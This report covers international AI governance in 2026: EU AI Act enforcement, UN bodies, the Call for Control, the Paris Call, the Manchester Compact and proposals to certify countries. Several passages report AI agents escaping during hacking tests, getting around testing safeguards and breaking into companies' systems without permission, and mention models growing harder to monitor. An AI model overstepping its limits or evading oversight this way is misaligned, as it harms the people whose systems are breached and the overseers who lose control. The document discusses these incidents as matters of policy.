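The Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval. Before release, the developer must evaluate the model itself, prepare the documents and notify the Commission if the model meets the test for systemic risk. It does not have to wait for an official to test the model or reply.

Developers must send the notification within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test, which can give officials time to prepare. A company planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations knows before the run starts that its model will qualify. The AI Office could then ask about the company's safety plans during training, although the Act gives the office no power to delay the launch until it finishes a review.

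This leaves the first decision to the company. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that companies should not put systems on the market that they themselves call very dangerous, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also saw a clear danger that competition would lead companies to release products without enough testing. The Act addresses that danger mainly by making companies fear the consequences of a release.

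### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or access to the source code. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid a longer dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

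A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €900 million for a developer with a turnover of €30 billion and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

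By early December 2026 the Commission was still at the first step, asking for information. Mätzler, a lawyer, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks.

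The requests soon became part of the response to escaped agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The incidents included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Claude models breaking into the systems of three companies during hacking tests. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

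In October the Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents, and by November it wanted more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites reporting that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against both companies would begin that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was studying the replies.

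Any such case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and the duty to assess risks from a model's development supports that reading. But a company could reply that the Act does not cover a model it had not yet released. If that argument succeeds, the EU will have little power over any developer's internal agents until the developer sells the model they run on.

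The Commission also needs evidence of its own. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Building them may take a while, judging by Britain's work on Zero Energy.

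### What the simplification package delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to simplify the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on high-risk systems were due to start. Those rules cover products, such as systems that rank job applicants, decide who gets a loan or mark exams, and not general-purpose models as such.

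The package moved the start of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date of their enforcement. After the Grok affair, it also added the ban on undressing apps.

OpenAI must already evaluate a frontier model for its ability to hack computers. But if a recruitment company uses that model to reject applicants, the high-risk duties for its product do not begin until December 2027. The 16-month delay gives companies and national authorities time to prepare, but it also postpones protection for people who lose a job or a loan to a faulty system.

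### Has the Act kept models out of Europe?

Europeans have often received AI products late or in reduced form, but the best-known cases involved privacy or competition rules rather than rules specific to AI. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 and to users in the EU in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator complained about missing information. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch, and at first offered only text chat. Meta had paused the launch in a dispute with the same regulator over training on people's posts. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones for about five months, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

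In September 2024, Meta also released two open-weight models that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still get the files, so the licence mainly deterred businesses that took legal advice. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and its main concern was again privacy.

All of these decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. They show that European law can delay a launch, but they are weak evidence about this Act, which has no waiting period. The Act could still slow a company that wants to finish its documents or fears a fine. A company also has reasons to blame regulation for a delay it would have needed anyway. In 2026 the more serious interruptions came from the US government, whose June order shut off Fable 5 and complicated ENISA's access to Mythos.

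Europe's rules can also benefit people elsewhere. When a developer tests a model's hacking skills or protects its weights to comply with EU rules, that work also covers every other country that uses the same model, and anyone can read the public summary of its training content. Duties like these spread more easily than limits on what a chatbot may say, because a company can choose to apply those limits only to users in Europe. But it is hard to credit the Act with the tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing plans for testing dangerous abilities in 2023. Its clearer effect is to give the AI Office a right to see evidence that companies could otherwise withhold.

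### American objections

The Trump administration regards European digital rules as a trade barrier. In July 2026, after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, the competition law that Apple cited (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The threat is still relevant to the AI Act because the companies supervised most closely under it are also American.

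The Act gives Mistral, a French developer, the same duties as OpenAI for a similar model, but most of the burden falls on foreign companies because Europe has so few frontier developers. That alone doesn't make the rules protectionist. A rule that models must not help intruders break into power stations protects Europeans whoever built the model. The charge of protectionism would be stronger if the Commission pursued American companies for faults it tolerated in Mistral. Its requests so far don't suggest this, since they also went to Chinese companies.

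The threat of retaliation may still affect the Commission's decisions. European carmakers could lose access to American customers if the Commission imposed a large fine, while few people would notice if it chose not to fine. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence the Commission's approach for years, and she urged it to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

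### A developer with no office in Europe

The Act is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the EU. In October 2026 Virkkunen said the Commission had sent binding requests to several Chinese companies, which she did not name. The Commission can fine a company that ignores its request, but the company may have nothing in Europe to seize, and a Chinese court is unlikely to help collect the fine. The authorised representative gives regulators someone to contact, but a company that denies European law applies to it, as DeepSeek did in Italy, may never appoint one.

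The Commission's influence then depends on how much the company wants European customers. Z.ai could lose paying users of its online service if it defied an order to withdraw a model. A group that only posts weights on a foreign website has less to lose. Even a successful recall of an open-weight model would only stop new downloads from official sources.

National authorities can order a European company to withdraw a risky product from the market even if a Chinese developer made the underlying model. This gives European buyers a reason to choose suppliers that answer the Commission's questions.

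### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty with a wider membership but much weaker powers. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The first ten signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

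The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks by other means. National security activities are exempt. The convention has no compute threshold and creates no body that can test a model, demand a developer's documents or impose a fine.

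The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect once five signatories have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States signed under President Biden but looks unlikely to ratify under President Trump, so the convention will probably not bind the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

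## United Nations bodies, China's organization and the 2026 calls for global oversight

The United Nations has a wider membership than the Council of Europe, including the United States, China and almost every country that receives their models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can test a model, demand a developer's documents or order a fix. In the autumn of 2026 several governments and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for more global oversight of AI.

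### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Panel assesses AI research and reports on it each year. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its mandate runs for three years. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the separate *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly asked for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence.

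The Dialogue is a two-day annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss the Panel's findings and compare their own rules. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", so delegates cannot draft a treaty there. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, and it relies on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The resolution limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

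### What the first report and the Geneva meeting produced

The Panel presented its preliminary first report when the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. The Panel also linked severe mental health harms to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

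The report also states that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The Panel has the same problem because it mostly works from research that others have finished. To work faster, it publishes shorter briefs between annual reports. When the first brief came out on 21 September, Guterres encouraged AI developers and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They can decline, and the Panel has no right to see a company's unpublished tests.

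The Geneva meeting was the first international AI forum to which all 193 UN members could send delegates, alongside companies and researchers. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, a guarantee of AI access for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Delegates could discuss these proposals but not turn them into commitments. At a private meeting of policy specialists later that month, some called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and saw no clear next step.

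The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, may have produced the most useful result. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Advocates of a system of review therefore need to offer governments something more, such as help with capacity-building, if they want most of them to support it.

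In January, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed doing this through a "roadmap", a single agreement with six annexes that the first two sessions would prepare. One annex would set out a common framework for testing frontier models, and another would arrange shared access to computing power and to data in many languages. A government that cared mostly about access would then have a reason to accept the testing framework too. But the Dialogue cannot negotiate the agreement, so governments would have to do that elsewhere.

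### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building the World AI Cooperation Organization, which prioritizes access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai.

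At the same conference in July 2026, 29 countries, equal to about 15% of the UN's membership, signed the agreement to establish the organisation. Such agreements usually take effect only after enough signatories have ratified them. In August, Tanner and colleagues still described the organisation as proposed.

Its appeal is strongest for countries with little AI of their own. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN agency's finding that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. A health minister in one of those countries needs computing power, trained staff and a working model now, and the dangers that a review of frontier models protects against may seem remote by comparison. China can offer open-weight models that countries can run without anyone's permission, and that offer became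 more attractive after an American order shut off Fable 5 a month before the signing.

Safety is one item among many in Chinese officials' plans. At the conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance". It also published examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries. A Chinese government research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, so the two groups could test the same models in ways that nobody can compare.

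If China hosts the organisation, supplies much of the technology and helps judge whether that technology is safe, it will also have a conflict of interest, and members will have reason to doubt a favourable verdict. The US Department of Commerce faces a similar suspicion when it tests Chinese models. A country that joins for access to the technology could reduce the problem by having someone else test the models, which open weights make possible.

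### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal to companies, governments and the UN. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, and the rest include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

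The leaders cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had learned of an Australian case, the Medicare breach, two days before the Call came out.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch. The signatories therefore had direct power over almost none of the developers they were addressing. American and Chinese officials had met the day before and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

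#### Testing before deployment

The first demand is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. Governments would have to pass laws to make the testing mandatory. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models, but they do not have to wait for an outsider's evaluation before deploying them.

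The leaders did not define a frontier model, explain who decides which evaluators are qualified, or say what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI may have been right to sell GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat AISI's hardest hacking test, but the Call provides no standard for judging that decision.

The word "deployment" is another problem. If it means only public release, this demand does not cover the incidents that prompted the Call, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests.

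#### Common standards and shared reports

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This is the easiest of the three to begin, because the signatories can start among themselves without asking the United States or China. Kenya, Singapore, Australia and Canada already take part in joint tests, and Australia is preparing a law on incident reports.

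Governments would still have to agree on what makes an incident "serious", how soon to report it and who receives the report. The leaders also did not promise any money for countries that cannot test models now. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Singapore already has an institute that can run such tests, but many other countries would need staff and computing power before they could use a shared standard.

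#### A new international institution

Finally, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing bodies and to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The leaders' text does not mention inspectors, although several scholars have designed bodies that would have them.

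When states would meet depends largely on the thresholds, which the leaders did not specify. If the threshold for hacking were the ability to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview would have crossed it in April 2026. If it were the ability to break into the harder Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it and GPT-6 Astra above it. States would meet about models that soon become ordinary if the threshold were low, but if it were high, they might first meet when attackers already have the model that crossed it.

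Someone must also measure the crossing in time. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra only after the model's release, so the institution would need confidential results before a release, and developers would have to agree to provide them. Even with those results, the states at the meeting could only advise the home state, unless they had also agreed in advance on what each of them would do.

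According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argues that a global treaty would take years, which he considers too slow. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. Governments can do that while they negotiate. But existing laws have gaps, such as the EU's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market, and a receiving state with a small market has little power to enforce its laws against a foreign developer.

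### The Paris Call

France did not sign in September but hosted its own meeting on 9 November, at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The EU had no official representatives at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although it is the only participant in these debates with binding rules for frontier models.

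The number of signatories depends on the date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the declaration, lists six governments and ten companies and describes the list as still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine governments. It lists nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

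Getting developers to sign was an improvement on the Call for Control, but the wording on testing is weaker. The companies promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic already let AISI test most of their models. Under this wording, either company could keep its current practice, including not giving AISI a model to test when the company judges that appropriate.

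All the signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The effect of this promise depends on how demanding each country's standards are, and it adds nothing where there are none.

Some of the other promises are more concrete. Developers commit to having ways of shutting down models under their control, explicitly including during training and internal use, which the Call for Control may not cover. This does not help with open-weight models once people have downloaded them. The signatories only acknowledge that users can strip out a model's safeguards and that this risk needs attention. Governments commit to confidential channels for employees to report dangers without retaliation. Such channels might have brought the Medicare breach to light sooner if someone at OpenAI had wanted to report it,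 though nobody has said so.

The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A ministry in Sierra Leone could then compare tests of two models without asking either developer, though the published results would leave out whatever the testers consider sensitive.

The commitments on incidents are looser. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and early signs of serious harm. This is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident and would probably include the Medicare breach. But there is no deadline for reports and no office to receive them, and the signatories will only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage,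 including damage across borders, but they don't say who should pay.

The published texts differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters needing immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it. None of the commitments that follow creates a way to verify anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

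### Britain's Manchester Compact and Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

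A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, just after Guterres's deadline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

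- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could put the second and third into law now, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. AISI told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence suggests they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the G20 promised that AI will always do what people want, it would be promising a scientific result that nobody has yet achieved. The G20 could more usefully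 agree on what developers must stop doing when they cannot demonstrate control.

The G20's main attraction is its membership, which includes the United States and China as well as large receiving states such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. But the group works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. A text that both Washington and Beijing accept may therefore contain little beyond what each would have done anyway. Most of the world's poorer countries are not members, although the African Union has a seat.

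The UN Panel found that the capacity of AI agents has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, it will be between 3.3 and 8 times as great by the Manchester summit as when Burnham proposed the Compact. Burnham acknowledged that the world cannot wait a year to act. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

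On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers also agreed to look for ways their AI governance initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

### How the four proposals compare

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Guterres's request | Manchester Compact |
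|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | Proposed on 30 November 2026 |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, later more than 30 countries | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | None, as it is a request to all countries | None yet; Britain wants the whole G20 |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Common framework, with outside evaluation "where appropriate" | For governments to negotiate | Checks by independent experts |
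| Incident sharing | Shared reports of serious incidents | Timely sharing of information and alerts | For governments to negotiate | Developers report quickly |
| Verification | A possible new institution would enable it | No mechanism | Independent oversight, in a form still to be agreed | Experts check developers, by a method still to be agreed |
| Deadline | None | None | About 23 November 2027 | 27–28 November 2027 |
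| Legal force | None | None | None | None yet |

The proposals are compatible, and five governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call by 10 November. The Paris Call's alerts could begin at once while the G20 negotiates standards and UN members discuss an institution. But the same few officials may have to attend all the talks, and each new declaration can look like progress without requiring any action. The next useful step would be for some signatories to add a time limit and a contact telephone number to one promise, such as sharing incident reports.

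### The American objection

President Trump rejects the idea that AI needs international guardrails. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In Geneva, the White House official Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

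There is a reasonable case for this position. American voters can remove the officials who regulate OpenAI but could not remove the head of an international agency. Some of the agency's members might use a review to learn a competitor's secrets or delay its products. American developers would probably follow the rules because courts and journalists watch them, while outsiders would struggle to see what happens in a Chinese data centre. Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if only honest developers followed a slow procedure.

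These are strong arguments against a global licensing agency, but none of the four proposals would create one. A developer can send another country an incident report without delaying a product or revealing how it trained a model. The difficulty of seeing into Chinese data centres also gives Washington a reason to want verification, since its controls do not reach China's developers and anyone can download GLM-5.3. Without an agreement on checks, the United States has to rely on espionage or on testing models after release.

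The American alternative also leaves other countries dependent on how well the home state reviews its own developers. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The National Security Agency and other bodies have far more money, but they examine models mainly for dangers to the United States.

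Many governments want both growth and oversight. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. That month the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Their leaders all signed the Call for Control three months later.

### A network instead of an overseer

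Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation but has doubts about a new global institution. He argues that too few public bodies can examine a frontier model, so governments depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. A global overseer would not fix this if its members had no experts of their own. He would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it.

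His model is the internet, which has no single governing body. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops the technical standards that let networks exchange data, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify connected machines, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Security developed in a similar way. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, engineers set up a response centre in the United States, and other countries and industries then created their own teams. In 1990 these teams formed an association, FIRST, through which they share information about attacks.

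For AI, Komaitis proposes common standards for tests and incident reports, secure ways to share sensitive information, and accreditation for institutes that can handle frontier models. Accredited institutes would get controlled access to the models. Tests in London and Nairobi should be comparable, and each institute would also look for problems that others might miss. For example, a researcher in Nairobi may notice a failure in a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would not think to test for.

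This is a good plan for testing how models behave in different places, and it resembles what the network of safety institutes has started to do. But the comparison with the internet is weaker when a developer is unwilling to cooperate. A network operator follows technical standards because otherwise its customers cannot reach anyone, while a developer that ignores a testing standard can still sell its model. Response teams can usually repair the systems they look after, but only the developer can repair a closed model. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, though he draws a lesson from the internet's institutions without proposing to copy them.

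A central body would help most by securing access to models for testing. Suppose 40 institutes each wanted to test models from ten developers. If each institute negotiated separately, they would need 400 agreements, and a developer could refuse the small countries without much consequence. If one body accredited the institutes and negotiated for all of them, it would need 40 accreditations and ten agreements. A developer that refused would be refusing 40 countries at once. The body could be quite small, and it would not have to test anything itself.

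A network also has no obvious way to decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Even if forty institutes each published a careful assessment, the decision might still rest with the developer and its home state. The Call's proposed institution could at least bring governments together to discuss it. The two ideas complement each other, with the institutes testing models and a small central body arranging access and calling meetings. Komaitis's warning is still useful for deciding what to fund first, because a central body without competent institutes would depend on the companies' own evidence.

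### States that receive models they did not review

Poorer countries complain instead that they receive systems they had no part in reviewing. Camelli and de Mooij counted 2,220 initiatives on AI governance worldwide in November 2025, yet 118 countries were outside the international ones. The UN Panel argues that countries are divided by their capacity to influence AI's development as well as by their access to it. The autumn's proposals only partly change this. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control at its launch, but Sierra Leone is the only African country on the Dutch list of the Paris Call's signatories.

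The usual reply is that including everyone takes too long, and that a good test protects people even if their government didn't help run it. If 193 governments had needed to approve Fable 5's safeguards, patients and businesses in all those countries might have waited months for a model most of them would have welcomed.

But this reply works only for dangers that are the same everywhere. People in receiving states are the most likely to notice failures in their own languages and clinics. Testers also choose which dangers to look for. A review body whose members all have their own power stations and banks to protect may spend most of its time on hacking and very little on bad advice to rural clinics.

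Geneva showed that a seat at a conference does not solve this, because a delegate without test results can only make a statement. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise could help more, but AISI can share only what developers and Washington let it test. It would be more practical to reserve places in pre-release tests for a few institutes from receiving states, which would not need a veto. Kenya's institute, for instance, could test a model on tasks in Kiswahili while AISI tested its hacking skills, and the developer would learn what faults both had found while it still had time to fix them.

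## Proposals to certify countries and inspect developers

The Call for Control asked UN members to explore a new institution but did not say how it would work. Academics have published designs for such an institution since at least 2023. Some would have an international body check whether each government regulates its AI developers properly. Others would have inspectors examine the developers themselves, along with their data centres and chips.

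### How jurisdictional certification would work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed the first approach, jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum safety standards and audit each country's regulation of civilian AI. Civilian AI here means all AI except systems built directly for armed forces or intelligence services. The IAIO would certify a country if its laws contained the standards and its regulator could enforce them. It would not approve individual companies or models.

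Because the IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, its members would pass laws banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country chips. A home state that reviews AI too little because other countries bear the harm would then have a reason to review it more strictly, since its developers would otherwise lose foreign sales.

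The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone training a model with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations | Describe the data, methods and hardware beforehand; have the risks evaluated; protect the weights |
| Company | Firms that train models above a set amount of compute | Show that systems are secure and that the firm has obeyed earlier rules |
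| Data centre | Sites with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips | Account for every chip, turn away unlicensed developers and report frontier training |

The suggested threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's, so DeepSeek's R1 would have needed a licence even though it falls below the EU threshold. The licences also reinforce each other, because a developer that avoided the first two would still need thousands of chips, and an operator that rented them to it would risk its own licence.

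### From a failed audit back to certification

Suppose an invented country, Veldania, has one frontier developer and sells $1.2 billion of AI services a year to IAIO members. Its parliament has copied the international standards into law, but its regulator has only six technical staff. The IAIO's auditors read the law, interview the regulator's staff and check a sample of files, but do not visit the developer. They pass Veldania's law but fail its enforcement, because the regulator licensed a model without confirming what hardware it was trained on and left an incident report unanswered for four months.

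The IAIO gives the government six months to fix this, and the government does nothing. When the certificate lapses, members' import laws bar Veldania's developer from selling access to its model in their markets. A Canadian company that sells hospital software built on the model has to switch models. Members also stop shipping advanced chips to Veldania. The country loses $100 million in sales each month, while a competent regulator would have cost it $30 million a year.

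After two months, Veldania's government asks for help. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a state can ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf, but the state's own authorities must still impose any penalty. IAIO staff monitor the developer while experts on loan from other members train the regulator. Eight months later, a second audit finds that the regulator checks hardware and answers incident reports within days. Veldania gets its certificate back, and members reopen their markets.

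The pressure depends on how much a country trades. If Veldania sold members only $12 million of AI services a year, losing those sales would cost it less than paying for a regulator. The monitoring service partly addresses this by letting countries share inspectors, which makes compliance much cheaper. A small exporter would probably also care more about losing access to chips and foreign models than about losing its own sales.

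Members would also be tempted to cheat, since refusing Veldania's products leaves their own customers worse off. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying from Veldania would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then enforce the restrictions by default, and a government would need to make a political effort to avoid doing so. This version would be harder to launch, and if one very large market left, others might follow.

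They also argue that such restrictions can comply with world trade law, which allows measures needed for safety or essential security. But a government could not use certification as a pretext for protecting its own industry or discriminate arbitrarily between countries. A published audit that used the same questions for every country would help it defend a refusal.

### Precedents in aviation, shipping and banking

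Aviation already has a system of this kind. Delegates from more than 50 governments met in Chicago in late 1944, and the Americans and the British disagreed over who should control routes and fares. *Look to the Skies*, from a UN Foundation newsletter, describes how the delegates left most of those questions to deals between pairs of countries. They did agree on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Their convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for national regulators to enforce.

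ICAO audits those regulators but, unlike national governments, cannot ground an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, assesses whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards and can bar that country's airlines if it does not. ICAO also helps countries fix the problems its audits find. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and other countries donated courses. The country resolved the serious safety concern that had prompted this help.

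Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Audits cannot explain the whole decline, because aircraft, radar and training also improved over that period. Still, the record shows that an industry can grow rapidly under strict common standards.

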